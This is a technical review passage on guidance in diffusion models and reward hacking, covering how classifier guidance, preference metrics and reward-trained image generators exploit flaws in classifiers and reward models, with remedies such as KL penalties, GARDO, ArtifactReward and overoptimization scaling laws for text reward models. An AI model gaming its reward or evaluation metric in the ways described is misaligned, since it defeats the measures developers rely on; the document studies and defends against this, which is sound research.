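Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on images with the same kind of noise as the diffusion model's inputs. They first used it to guide a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs without labels. At a guidance scale of 1, the classifier assigned the intended class a probability of about 50% for the final images, but the images did not look like that class. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the images for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" looked like corgis.

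The images at the lower scale were mild exploits, and more optimization pressure removed them, whereas in reward hacking more pressure makes exploits worse. Something in the system must have been inaccurate, since an exact classifier and diffusion model would already produce ordinary pictures of the class at w = 1.

The table includes results for a second diffusion model, which also received the class label as an input. FID and the *Inception score* both depend on Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. FID compares the classifier's activations on generated and real images, and lower is better. The Inception score is high when the classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary. *Precision* is the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and *recall* is the share of real images that the generated ones cover.

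| Diffusion model | Classifier scale | FID | Inception score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 26.2 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 12.0 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With labels | none | 10.9 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 4.6 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 9.1 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

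These results helped diffusion models overtake the leading image generators of the time. Dhariwal and Nichol note that they could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples. The high scale reduced the variety of the images, as measured by recall.

### Whether guidance fools the metrics

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, raised the possibility that classifier guidance improves FID and the Inception score by acting as an adversarial attack. Both guidance and adversarial attacks follow a classifier's gradient, and both metrics also rely on a classifier, Inception-V3. Adversarial patterns often transfer between networks, so a pattern that raises the guiding classifier's score for "corgi" might also raise Inception-V3's, improving the metrics without improving the picture.

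To test whether guidance needs a classifier at all, they trained one diffusion network to work both with and without a class label, by hiding the label from it at random during training. *Classifier-free guidance* runs this network twice at each step and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(x) + w·(ε(x, y) − ε(x))

Here ε(x, y) is the predicted noise when the network sees the label, and ε(x) is its prediction without the label. Rearranging Bayes's rule explains the formula. Since log p(y|x) equals log p(x|y) − log p(x) plus a constant, the difference between the two predictions is proportional to the gradient of an *implicit classifier*. At w = 1, the result is simply the prediction with the label. (Ho and Salimans number their scales one lower, so that 0 means no guidance.)

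On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, raising w from 1 to 1.3 improved FID from 7.27 to 2.43, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance. Raising w further to 5 worsened FID to 21.53 but increased the Inception score from 158 to 421.

Ho and Salimans conclude that guidance can improve these metrics without attacking a classifier. They add that their steps are not generally the gradient of an implicit classifier, because the outputs of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function. This argument is weaker than the first, since the steps could still be very close to such a gradient. If the implicit classifier has errors, a large w still magnifies them.

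The experiment shows that improvements of this size don't require adversarial patterns. This makes it more likely that the 2021 results didn't depend on them either, but it doesn't show that classifier guidance produced none. The experiment also reveals a simpler way to inflate a metric. The Inception score is designed to rise when images are labeled confidently, so a sampler that concentrates on the most typical pictures can raise it to 421 even as the collection as a whole becomes less like real photographs.

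### Gradients that accuracy does not control

A classifier can be accurate and still have useless gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give two arguments for this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. The first is that adding the same function g(x) to every raw class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing any of the probabilities. If the scores are 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", for example, the probabilities depend only on the difference of 2, which stays the same when g(x) is added to both.

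This doesn't apply to classifier guidance, because guidance uses the gradient of log p(y|x), which stays the same when all the raw scores shift together. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, by Kawar, Ganz and Elad, nevertheless cites it as a reason to distrust ordinary classifiers in guidance.

Srinivas and Fleuret's second argument does apply. Suppose we add a ripple, ε·sin(m·(sum of the pixel values)), to the training loss, which for the correct class is −log p(y|x). With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss never changes by more than 0.001, so accuracy hardly changes, but the loss's derivative with respect to each pixel can change by as much as 10. Training on the loss alone therefore does little to prevent such ripples.

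They also trained networks on CIFAR-100 whose gradients differed much more than their accuracy. They made images by gradient ascent on a raw class score and had a separately trained network classify them:

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With a term that worsens the gradients | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| With a penalty on long gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

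So a loss of about three points of accuracy can accompany a collapse in image quality. But the search optimized raw scores, so this is only indirect evidence about guidance.

Noise can also make a classifier's guidance unreliable. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier trained on clean photographs of faces. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noising process, and its gradient changed abruptly between neighbouring noise levels. Giving it the diffusion model's prediction of the finished image, as EnergyDPS does, restored much of its accuracy but left its gradient less stable than that of a classifier trained on noisy images. Averaging the gradient over many steps closed most of the remaining gap.

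*GradCheck* (2024) compared samples guided by a classifier trained on noisy images with samples guided by one trained on clean images. Each classifier then classified its own samples. The noise-trained classifier assigned its samples to the target class over 80 percentage points more often, and their FID was 100 points lower. Guidance from the clean-trained classifier had failed to raise even that classifier's own score, because its gradients were too erratic to produce exploits or good images.

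### Guidance by a robust classifier

Kawar, Ganz and Elad combined training on noisy images with adversarial training. They added diffusion noise to each training image, then altered it in up to seven gradient steps within an L2 limit of 0.5, stopping once the classifier got it wrong. They argue that this gives training some control over the classifier's gradients, because the attack follows those gradients and changing them changes the loss.

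They used the classifier to guide Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model for ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, with the scale that gave each classifier its best FID:

| Guidance | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust noise-trained classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Most of the improvement in FID came from guidance itself, and very little from robustness. A robust classifier kept all of the gain from ordinary guidance, although its gradients contain far less speckle. It should have lost much of that gain if ordinary guidance had worked mainly by fooling Inception-V3 with speckle.

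Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair made with the same class and starting noise, and asked which image was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the image guided by the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the one guided by the ordinary classifier, and the rest expressed no preference. By majority vote, people preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%.

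The survey doesn't isolate the effect of robustness, because the robust classifier also used twice the guidance scale, and stronger guidance tends to make individual pictures more convincing. When both used a scale of 1, the ordinary classifier's precision (0.80) and recall (0.53) were slightly below the robust one's, and the same held at scales of 2 and 4. The advantage seems real but small, and on CIFAR-10 it almost vanished, with a best FID of 7.58 against 7.62.

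### Correcting a flow with a robust classifier

Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026) have since found another use for such gradients, in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*. A *flow model* resembles a diffusion model but turns noise into an image along a smooth path, without adding fresh noise on the way. Their method relies on the fact that the model can also run backwards. Running it backwards from real photographs gives intermediate images that would lead to perfect results if the model ran forwards again, whereas running it forwards from noise gives intermediate images that lead to slightly flawed results.

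They trained a robust classifier to tell the two kinds of intermediate image apart at each point in time. While generating a picture, they followed the classifier's gradient towards the kind that leads to photographs. They also trained the classifier so that its gradient would point back towards such images after small random displacements.

On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. Without adversarial training, additional corrections helped only inconsistently, which supports the case for robust gradients. But a denoising network trained on the reversed paths did slightly better than the classifier, reaching 3.45 with one correction and 3.37 with eleven, even though its training included none of the flawed intermediate images. The uncorrected flow also reached 3.58 with a more accurate solver that used about three times as many network evaluations.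 Some of the gain may therefore come from repairing numerical errors rather than from what the classifier learned about images.

### Why strong guidance oversaturates images

Most image generators now use classifier-free guidance, which *Generative Models* (2026) calls a standard component of modern diffusion and flow models. When it fails at high guidance scales, it typically produces garish colour and harsh contrast rather than speckle. Ho and Salimans had already noticed saturated colours in their strongly guided samples.

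Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, trace the colours to one part of the guidance update. In terms of predicted clean images, classifier-free guidance computes

D̂ = D(y) + (w − 1)·Δ

D(y) is the prediction with the label, and Δ is the difference between the predictions with and without it. Δ is the sum of a part parallel to D(y) and a part at right angles to it. Adding the parallel part multiplies every pixel value in D(y) by the same number. If the parallel part is 5% as long as D(y) and the guidance weight w is 15, that number is 1 + 14 × 0.05, or 1.7. Because mid-grey is usually stored as zero, this multiplication pushes colours towards their extremes.

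When Sadat and colleagues applied only the parallel part of the update, saturation rose and quality barely changed. The other part improved quality without oversaturation. Their method, *adaptive projected guidance*, shrinks the parallel part, limits the size of each update, and subtracts some of the previous updates. For one ImageNet model at w = 4, it improved FID from 10.42 to 6.49 and recall from 0.48 to 0.62, with no loss of precision. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found the same problem when a weaker model replaces the prediction without a label. The parallel part was 50% to 60% as long as the update, and removing it raised the usable scale from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3.

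Other researchers explain the colours differently. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, attribute them to redundant information that builds up in the image's low frequencies (its broad, gradual variations), and reduce the weight of that information. This may be much the same effect, since photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies and multiplying a whole image strengthens those most. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) and *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance* (2026) attribute the damage to steps that leave the surface on which realistic images lie. The simplest remedy, which *Diffusion Models* (2025) lists among several, is to clip extreme pixel values at each step.

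Oversaturation may also come from the step size. Zhang (2026), in *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator*, analyses a simplified model and concludes that the numerical solver causes oversaturation in one-step sampling, not the distribution that guidance targets. Changing one coefficient improved FID in all nine settings tested on CIFAR-10. Large steps can't explain all the problems at high guidance scales, though. In Ho and Salimans's experiment, FID at w = 5 was 21.55 with 128 steps and 21.45 with 1,024, although much of the deterioration at that scale was probably lost variety rather than oversaturated colour.

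The need for strong guidance may reflect a weakness in the generator. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) argues that guidance amplifies the features that distinguish a group of images and pulls samples towards a central point. The analysis assumes that the model represents photographs poorly when it is given no label, so better models might gain less from guidance.

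### Metrics that reward too much guidance

Users usually choose the scale by comparing quality metrics or human ratings across several values, but *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) notes that different metrics can favour different scales. Some metrics favour scales that visibly damage the image. *Guidance Matters* (2026) generated "An astronaut riding a horse" with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, and scored the results with HPS v2, a network trained to predict which images people prefer. The score rose from 31.45 at a scale of 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, though the picture had begun to deteriorate. Over a larger set of prompts, most of the metrics tested kept rising up to a scale of 20. The exceptions were a predictor of aesthetic quality and PickScore, another preference model.

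Stronger guidance probably raises these scores for two reasons. It makes the image match the prompt more closely, which the metrics are meant to measure. People also tend to like vivid colours, so a model trained on their choices learns to give saturated images higher scores, even when they are more saturated than nearly all of its training images may be. The higher score may be correct at moderate guidance scales, but at high scales the saturated image is an exploit. The sampler never follows the metric's gradient, but selecting a scale or a method by its score applies enough optimization pressure to produce the exploit.

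*Guidance Matters* tested how far this bias explains the success of newer guidance methods. At each step, it split a method's update into a part along the ordinary guidance direction and a part perpendicular to it. The length of the first part gives an *effective scale*. It then compared each method with ordinary classifier-free guidance set to that scale instead of the default. All eight methods won less often than they did against the default, and raising the ordinary scale could compete with most of them.

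One of the eight methods was a deliberate decoy. It blanks out random words of the prompt and uses the prediction for this weaker prompt as an additional source of guidance. Its preference scores rose significantly under the usual evaluation, although it did not really improve the images. Adaptive projected guidance, by contrast, removes the excess saturation that these metrics reward, and it scored lower than standard guidance.

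## Image generators trained against reward models

Guidance steers one picture at a time and leaves the generator unchanged. Developers can also adjust the generator's weights so that all its pictures tend to score higher. Asking people to rate every image would be impractical, so a *reward model* supplies the ratings. One example is HPS, the preference model whose scores kept rising under strong guidance. Other rewards check a single property. An object detector can check whether a picture contains two dogs, and a text-recognition model can check the spelling on a shop sign.

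### Two ways to train on a reward

Training raises the average of r(x, c), the reward for an image x generated for a prompt c. One method is *direct backpropagation*, which *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes as a loop of two steps. The generator first makes images with its current weights. Training then updates those weights by backpropagating the gradient of the reward through the reward model, the image and the denoising steps. This method needs a differentiable reward and a lot of memory.

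*Reinforcement learning* needs only the value of the reward. It treats the random draw at each denoising step as a choice. Once the image is finished, the update makes the choices behind high-scoring images more probable and those behind low-scoring images less probable. A common version, GRPO, generates a group of images for the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

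The larger an image's advantage, the more the update favours it.

### Why the generator finds the reward's flaws

A preference model learns from a limited set of rated images, and its scores are reliable only for images similar to those. Training a generator against it shifts the generator's output toward higher scores, which may take it far from that set. Rewards that measure only one property have a more obvious flaw. For example, a text-recognition model gives the top score to an image with a correctly spelled shop sign, however bad the rest of the image is.

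He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use a formal definition of reward hacking from earlier work. A reward R̃ is *hackable* for a starting generator π₀ if

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R) for some π that maximizes J(π, R̃)

R is the true reward, and J(π, R) is its average over the images that generator π makes. Training the generator to maximize the learned reward can leave J(π, R) lower than it was before training.

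Under this definition, the same reward can be safe for a poor generator and hackable for a good one. The definition is also stricter than ordinary usage, because it excludes cases where true quality rises during training and then falls only part of the way back, leaving the final generator better than the first. It is hard to apply directly because real training stops short of the maximum and nobody can measure R. Experiments use human judgements or other models' scores in place of R.

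### Four rewards and their faults

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that builds an image piece by piece instead of denoising it. They used about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with each of four rewards: HPS; the object detector Grounding DINO (GDino); a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt (ORM); and HPS combined with GDino.

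| Reward | What rose | What fell | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Correct objects, match to the prompt | Oversaturated colour |
| GDino | GDino | Preference, aesthetic and quality scores | Bare, object-centred scenes |
| ORM | ORM | Preference, aesthetic and quality scores | Bare, object-centred scenes |
| HPS + GDino | Both, more moderately | No single clear pattern | Oversaturated colour |

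When HPS was the only reward, the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Three other scores, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any reward. A larger version of Janus-Pro behaved similarly.

Each reward's typical faults follow from what it measures. HPS favours vivid colour, as it did in guided images, and a detector can easily find an object against a plain background. All four rewards also led to distortions, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

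To find out why training did not remove these distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one was visibly distorted. The table shows how often each reward gave the undistorted image the higher score. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

| Reward | Undamaged higher | Tie | Damaged higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
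| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward (preference) | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS scores the undamaged image higher barely more often than chance. GDino and ORM usually give both images the same score, but when the scores differ, the undamaged image scores higher about three times in four. Training on them therefore does little to encourage or discourage distortions. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score give the damaged image a higher score in about 60% of pairs, so training on them could make distortions more common.

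ArtifactReward is Hong and colleagues' remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts images, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the reward is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". An automatic procedure improved the question using about 200 labelled images, repeatedly rewriting it in response to errors and keeping the best versions. If those images overlap with the test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is somewhat too high.

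Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward. On a benchmark called WISE, GPT-4o rated the realism of the results for a small and a large version of Janus-Pro:

| Training reward | Small, alone | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large, alone | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
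| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. It usually improved the match to the prompt too, but often lowered the aesthetic rating, probably because the colours were less vivid.

In the columns without ArtifactReward, the effect of training depends on the starting generator. Every reward raised all three of the small model's WISE ratings. For the large model, HPS raised the aesthetic rating but lowered realism and the match to the prompt. If GPT-4o's overall rating stands in for the true reward, HPS training improved the weaker generator and harmed the stronger one.

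GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL are both language models that accept images, so they may make some of the same mistakes about what looks real. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark with different judges, where the total score rose from 0.931 to 0.955 for the small model with HPS, and from 0.985 to 0.993 with HPS and GDino. Longer training could also lead the generator to exploit flaws in ArtifactReward, which still scored the damaged image higher in 39 pairs.

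The faults vary with the reward. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that, late in training, one generator began adding people to scenes for no reason and drifted towards an animated style. These faults and most of Janus-Pro's are easy to see, unlike the speckle that fools classifiers.

### The KL penalty and what it costs

The standard remedy is to subtract λ·KL(π‖π₀) from the average reward, which penalizes moving away from the starting generator. As with language models, the ideal result is the tilted distribution, with an optimization pressure of 1/λ. The penalty is simple to compute for a diffusion model. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) gives it as ‖μ − μ₀‖²/(2σ²) per denoising step, where μ and μ₀ are the means that the current and starting generators predict and σ² is the variance of the added noise.

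He and colleagues measured the penalty's drawbacks. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps on GenEval, a reward that uses a detector to check for the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. HPSv3 and PickScore are preference models that were not used in training. Diversity is the average DINOv3 distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
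|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 15.6 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 25.0 |

The KL penalty kept the other scores at or above their starting levels, except for a negligible drop in diversity, but GenEval rose only slightly more than half as much as it did without the penalty.

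The run with the KL penalty also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, rewards of 0.280, 0.281 and 0.282 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so meaningless differences can affect training as much as real ones. Removing the division without adding a penalty raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

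The penalty can also prevent a generator from learning something new. He et al. trained the same model to draw one to nine objects and tested it on ten. It succeeded 1% of the time before training, 28% after training without a penalty, 27% with λ = 0.01 and 9% with λ = 0.04.

Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, argue that the penalty mostly slows reward hacking. When their runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images had similar faults. This is plausible in theory because, for a given average reward, the penalty favours the output closest to the starting generator, and a small distortion may be closer than a real improvement.

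Results from He and colleagues with another algorithm, DiffusionNFT, suggest that the penalty can do more than that. Without it, GenEval reached 0.94 after 400 steps, but HPSv3 fell to 5.66. With it, GenEval took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90, and HPSv3 rose to 10.04. This gap in HPSv3 is too large to dismiss easily, although the two runs did not reach exactly the same reward and both lost much of their diversity, ending at 11.8 and 13.7.

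The penalty can also compare the generator with real images instead of with the starting generator. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a method called DDRL that uses the KL divergence in the other direction, from a fixed dataset to the generator. This penalizes the generator for making real images improbable, but it is a weaker defence against occasional bad images than KL(π‖data). If 10% of a generator's output is of a kind that never occurs in the data and the rest matches the data perfectly, DDRL's penalty is only −log 0.9, or about 0.11, while KL(π‖data) is infinite.

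### Penalizing only the suspicious images

GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose training reward looks unreliable. For each image, He and colleagues compute the share of the batch that it outscores on the training reward, then subtract the average share that it outscores on two other reward models, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 20% on the others has a gap of 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70. The penalty applies to the images with the largest gaps, initially 10% of the images.

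He and colleagues also replace the reference generator π₀ with the current one whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, and at least every 100 steps. They multiply each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, again measured by DINOv3. This gives good images more weight when they differ from the others, without rewarding bad images for being unusual.

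GARDO matched the GenEval score of training without a penalty and avoided most of the damage. But HPSv3 and PickScore ended slightly below their starting values and below their values under the ordinary KL penalty. The evaluation lists Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among its "unseen" scores, although GARDO uses both to decide which images to penalize. The improvement in diversity is not independent evidence either, because training rewards distance in the same DINOv3 features used to measure it.

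Another risk of replacing the reference generator is a slow drift into a flaw, because the method limits how far the generator moves between replacements but not how far it moves in total. When He and colleagues trained on a text-reading reward, the HPSv3 score was 9.75 after 600 steps, just above its starting value, and 9.51 after 1,400. This small decline is consistent with such a drift.

### Why staying close in noise space is not enough

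Another way to raise the reward is to leave a diffusion model's weights alone and optimize the noise it starts from. Direct noise optimization (DNO) does this while keeping the noise plausible, in the hope that the image will be plausible too. Zhai, Singh and colleagues argue in *MIRA* (2025) that this does not work, because two similar noise inputs can lead to very different images.

Their proof uses a toy generator that works on a single number. It starts from x_T = z and repeats

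xₜ₋₁ = θ·xₜ + noise

for T steps, where θ stands for the network and the noise has variance σ². The final value has mean θ^T·z and a variance that does not depend on z. For two starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the outputs is therefore the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance. If θ is greater than 1, this comes to

KL = (z₁ − z₂)² · θ^(2T)(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^(2T) − 1))

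When there are many steps, the divergence is close to (z₁ − z₂)²(θ² − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and starting values 0.1 apart, it is about 0.015 if θ is 2 and about 50 if θ is 100. So no single limit on the noise guarantees similar outputs for every generator. But for a fixed θ and σ, the divergence shrinks to zero as the starting values come together, so a tight enough limit would work for any one toy generator. Zhai and colleagues' example pictures, in which tiny changes of noise produce clearly different images, are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

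MIRA instead penalizes an estimate of the KL divergence between the images produced from the original noise and from the optimized noise. Calculating the exact value takes too much computation, so MIRA compares the denoising network's gradient estimates along the two paths. Zhai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to optimize Aesthetic Score for pictures of 45 animals. They then had GPT-4o compare each result with the ordinary output, instructing it to consider the prompt and the reward and to avoid garish colour.

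| Method | Aesthetic Score | Preferred to ordinary output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 5.37 | – |
| DNO | 9.04 | 42% |
| Best of 50 ordinary images | 6.11 | 56% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% |

DNO greatly raised the score but made the images worse. For a prompt requesting a fly, it produced an attractive image with no fly in it. In a separate study, 100 people compared images from the two methods and preferred MIRA's to DNO's in 80% of comparisons. With the newer SDXL model, the figure was only 56%.

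But MIRA achieved less than a tenth of DNO's gain in reward, so much of its advantage may come from optimizing less. It would be fairer to compare MIRA with DNO stopped at the same reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of 50 ordinary images gave a higher reward than MIRA and did almost as well with GPT-4o (56% against 60%, a difference of two of the 45 prompts).

### Combining several rewards

If reward models have different flaws, an image that exploits one should score poorly on another. GARDO uses this to find suspicious images. Developers can also train on a weighted sum of several rewards.

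Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone soon produced images with the right objects but little or no background. Adding HPS restored richer scenes. It delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and they still recommend stopping training early. Combining rewards also slows progress on GenEval. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.976 when trained on GenEval alone and 0.924 when trained on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together. Combining rewards also can't remove a flaw that all of them share. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, neither HPS nor GDino reliably penalized distortions, and training on both did not remove them.

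Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute reward hacking to using one target for all prompts. Existing methods minimize a constant minus the weighted rewards, although the highest score that a good image can reach varies from prompt to prompt. The constant has no effect on the gradient, so it cannot cause hacking. Hacking seems to occur because training keeps trying to increase the reward after a prompt has reached its limit, when only exploits can still raise it.

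Their method therefore sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, it generates many candidate images and keeps those that no other candidate matches or beats on every reward. It then trains the generator to move its other images towards these candidates' scores. Since the generator has already reached these scores, they limit how far the search can go. After removing the reward models most prone to hacking, the method collects new targets during training, which loosens that limit.

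Ba and colleagues report a human win rate of nearly 80%. They also count how many images improve on every reward, since an average can rise while many images get worse. With four rewards, 17% of images improved on all of them, compared with about 6% expected by chance if each reward were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. Most images still got worse on at least one reward.

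Researchers have also tried to improve the reward itself. The approaches *NormGuard* (2026) lists are larger reward models, comparisons between pairs of images, and rewards from networks that detect generated images. He et al. object that larger models are still unreliable on unfamiliar images, and that comparing every pair takes much more computing.

### Whether gradients make hacking worse

Direct backpropagation trains the generator by following the reward's gradient through the pixels, as an adversarial attack does. Hong and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Yinan Zhang and others that this causes worse reward hacking than reinforcement learning, which uses only the reward's value.

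Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, give some support for the comparison with adversarial attacks. They define a reward's *sharpness* as the most it can fall when an image changes very slightly. As they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 by backpropagation on HPS, higher sharpness correlated with lower scores from PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). All these quantities change during training, so the correlations don't show that sharpness causes the lower scores.

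Their remedy is to train on the lowest reward within a small distance ρ of each image, which they approximate as

r(x − ρ·∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖)

Kim and Sim also apply a similar small change to the generator's weights, and report that each change reduces hacking and that the two work best together. This should remove rewards that depend on an exact pattern of pixels. It is less likely to help with oversaturated colour or an unwanted person, which a tiny change to the image would not remove.

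Hacking does not require gradients from the reward model, because Hong and colleagues and He and colleagues found it with reinforcement learning. Tighkhorshid and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a fast image generator to imitate a slower one. The reward kept rising after image quality had stopped improving, so they used FID instead of the reward to decide when to stop training.

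They also point out that backpropagation and reinforcement learning estimate the same gradient on average if the generator makes the same random choices. Suppose an image is one number x, and the reward is x + 0.001·sin(10,000x), where the sine term adds a tiny ripple. If the generator draws x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, backpropagation averages slopes between −9 and 11. The ripple's slopes cancel, so the average is almost exactly 1. Reinforcement learning arrives at the same average from the rewards alone.

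If the generator adds no noise, x has an exact value, and backpropagation can move it to the nearest peak of the ripple. One ripple adds only 0.001 to the reward, but an image has many thousands of pixel values, so these gains can add up. The important difference between the methods may therefore be whether random noise blurs narrow flaws, and gradients may matter mainly because they speed up the search. Broad flaws, such as a preference for vivid colour, survive the blurring, so both methods can exploit them. A direct test would train the same generator on the same reward with each method and compare the images at equal reward.

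### Checking that an improvement is real

A *held-out reward*, one not used in training, is the easiest check, but its flaws need to differ from those of the training reward. Kim and Sim acknowledge this when they use PickScore and ImageReward in place of human preference. HPS and PickScore are both versions of CLIP trained on human choices, and Aesthetic Score also relies on CLIP's features. When Ba and colleagues trained on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3% and the score from a preference model called ICT rose by 6.2%, while scores from two other preference models fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. Someone who had checked only ICT would have concluded that the images had improved. For distortions, the paired test is more informative than another preference score because it directly measures whether a reward responds to the fault.

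Human raters avoid this problem only if they compare the trained generator with the starting one. In Zhai and colleagues' human study, raters instead compared MIRA's images with those from DNO, which GPT-4o had rated worse than the ordinary output. The raters' preference for MIRA therefore does not show that it improved the generator.

Neither check detects lost variety, since a rater or a reward model usually judges one image at a time. When He and colleagues applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, all five of their other image scores ended higher than the starting generator's, but diversity fell by a third, from 21.8 to 14.6.

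## Text reward models that score gibberish above good answers

Developers of language models train against reward models too. A text reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response that a person preferred. The usual method relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns two scores into a prediction:

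P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual label. This loss is 0.31 if the person preferred A and 1.31 if they preferred B, so a wrong prediction changes the weights more.

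The training loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. The loss also covers only the responses in the training pairs. If no pair compares gibberish with a real answer, training doesn't directly force gibberish to score low.

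### The overoptimization law

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a generator can raise a reward model's score before its responses get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimized responses against the small models, and scored the results with the large one. They treated the large model's score, which they called the *gold* reward, as the true one.

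They optimized in two ways. *Best-of-n selection* draws n responses from the generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the results for each reward model. Nobody derived these formulas from theory. But Gao and colleagues chose the one for best-of-n from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

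Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n (made-up values). The slope of R is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4. The gold reward peaks there at 1. Best-of-n selection has a KL divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at n ≈ 147. Choosing from more responses makes the chosen one worse on average, although the small model's score keeps rising. At about 24 million responses, the whole gain has disappeared. Stopping early, at the best of 16, already achieves 90% of the maximum.

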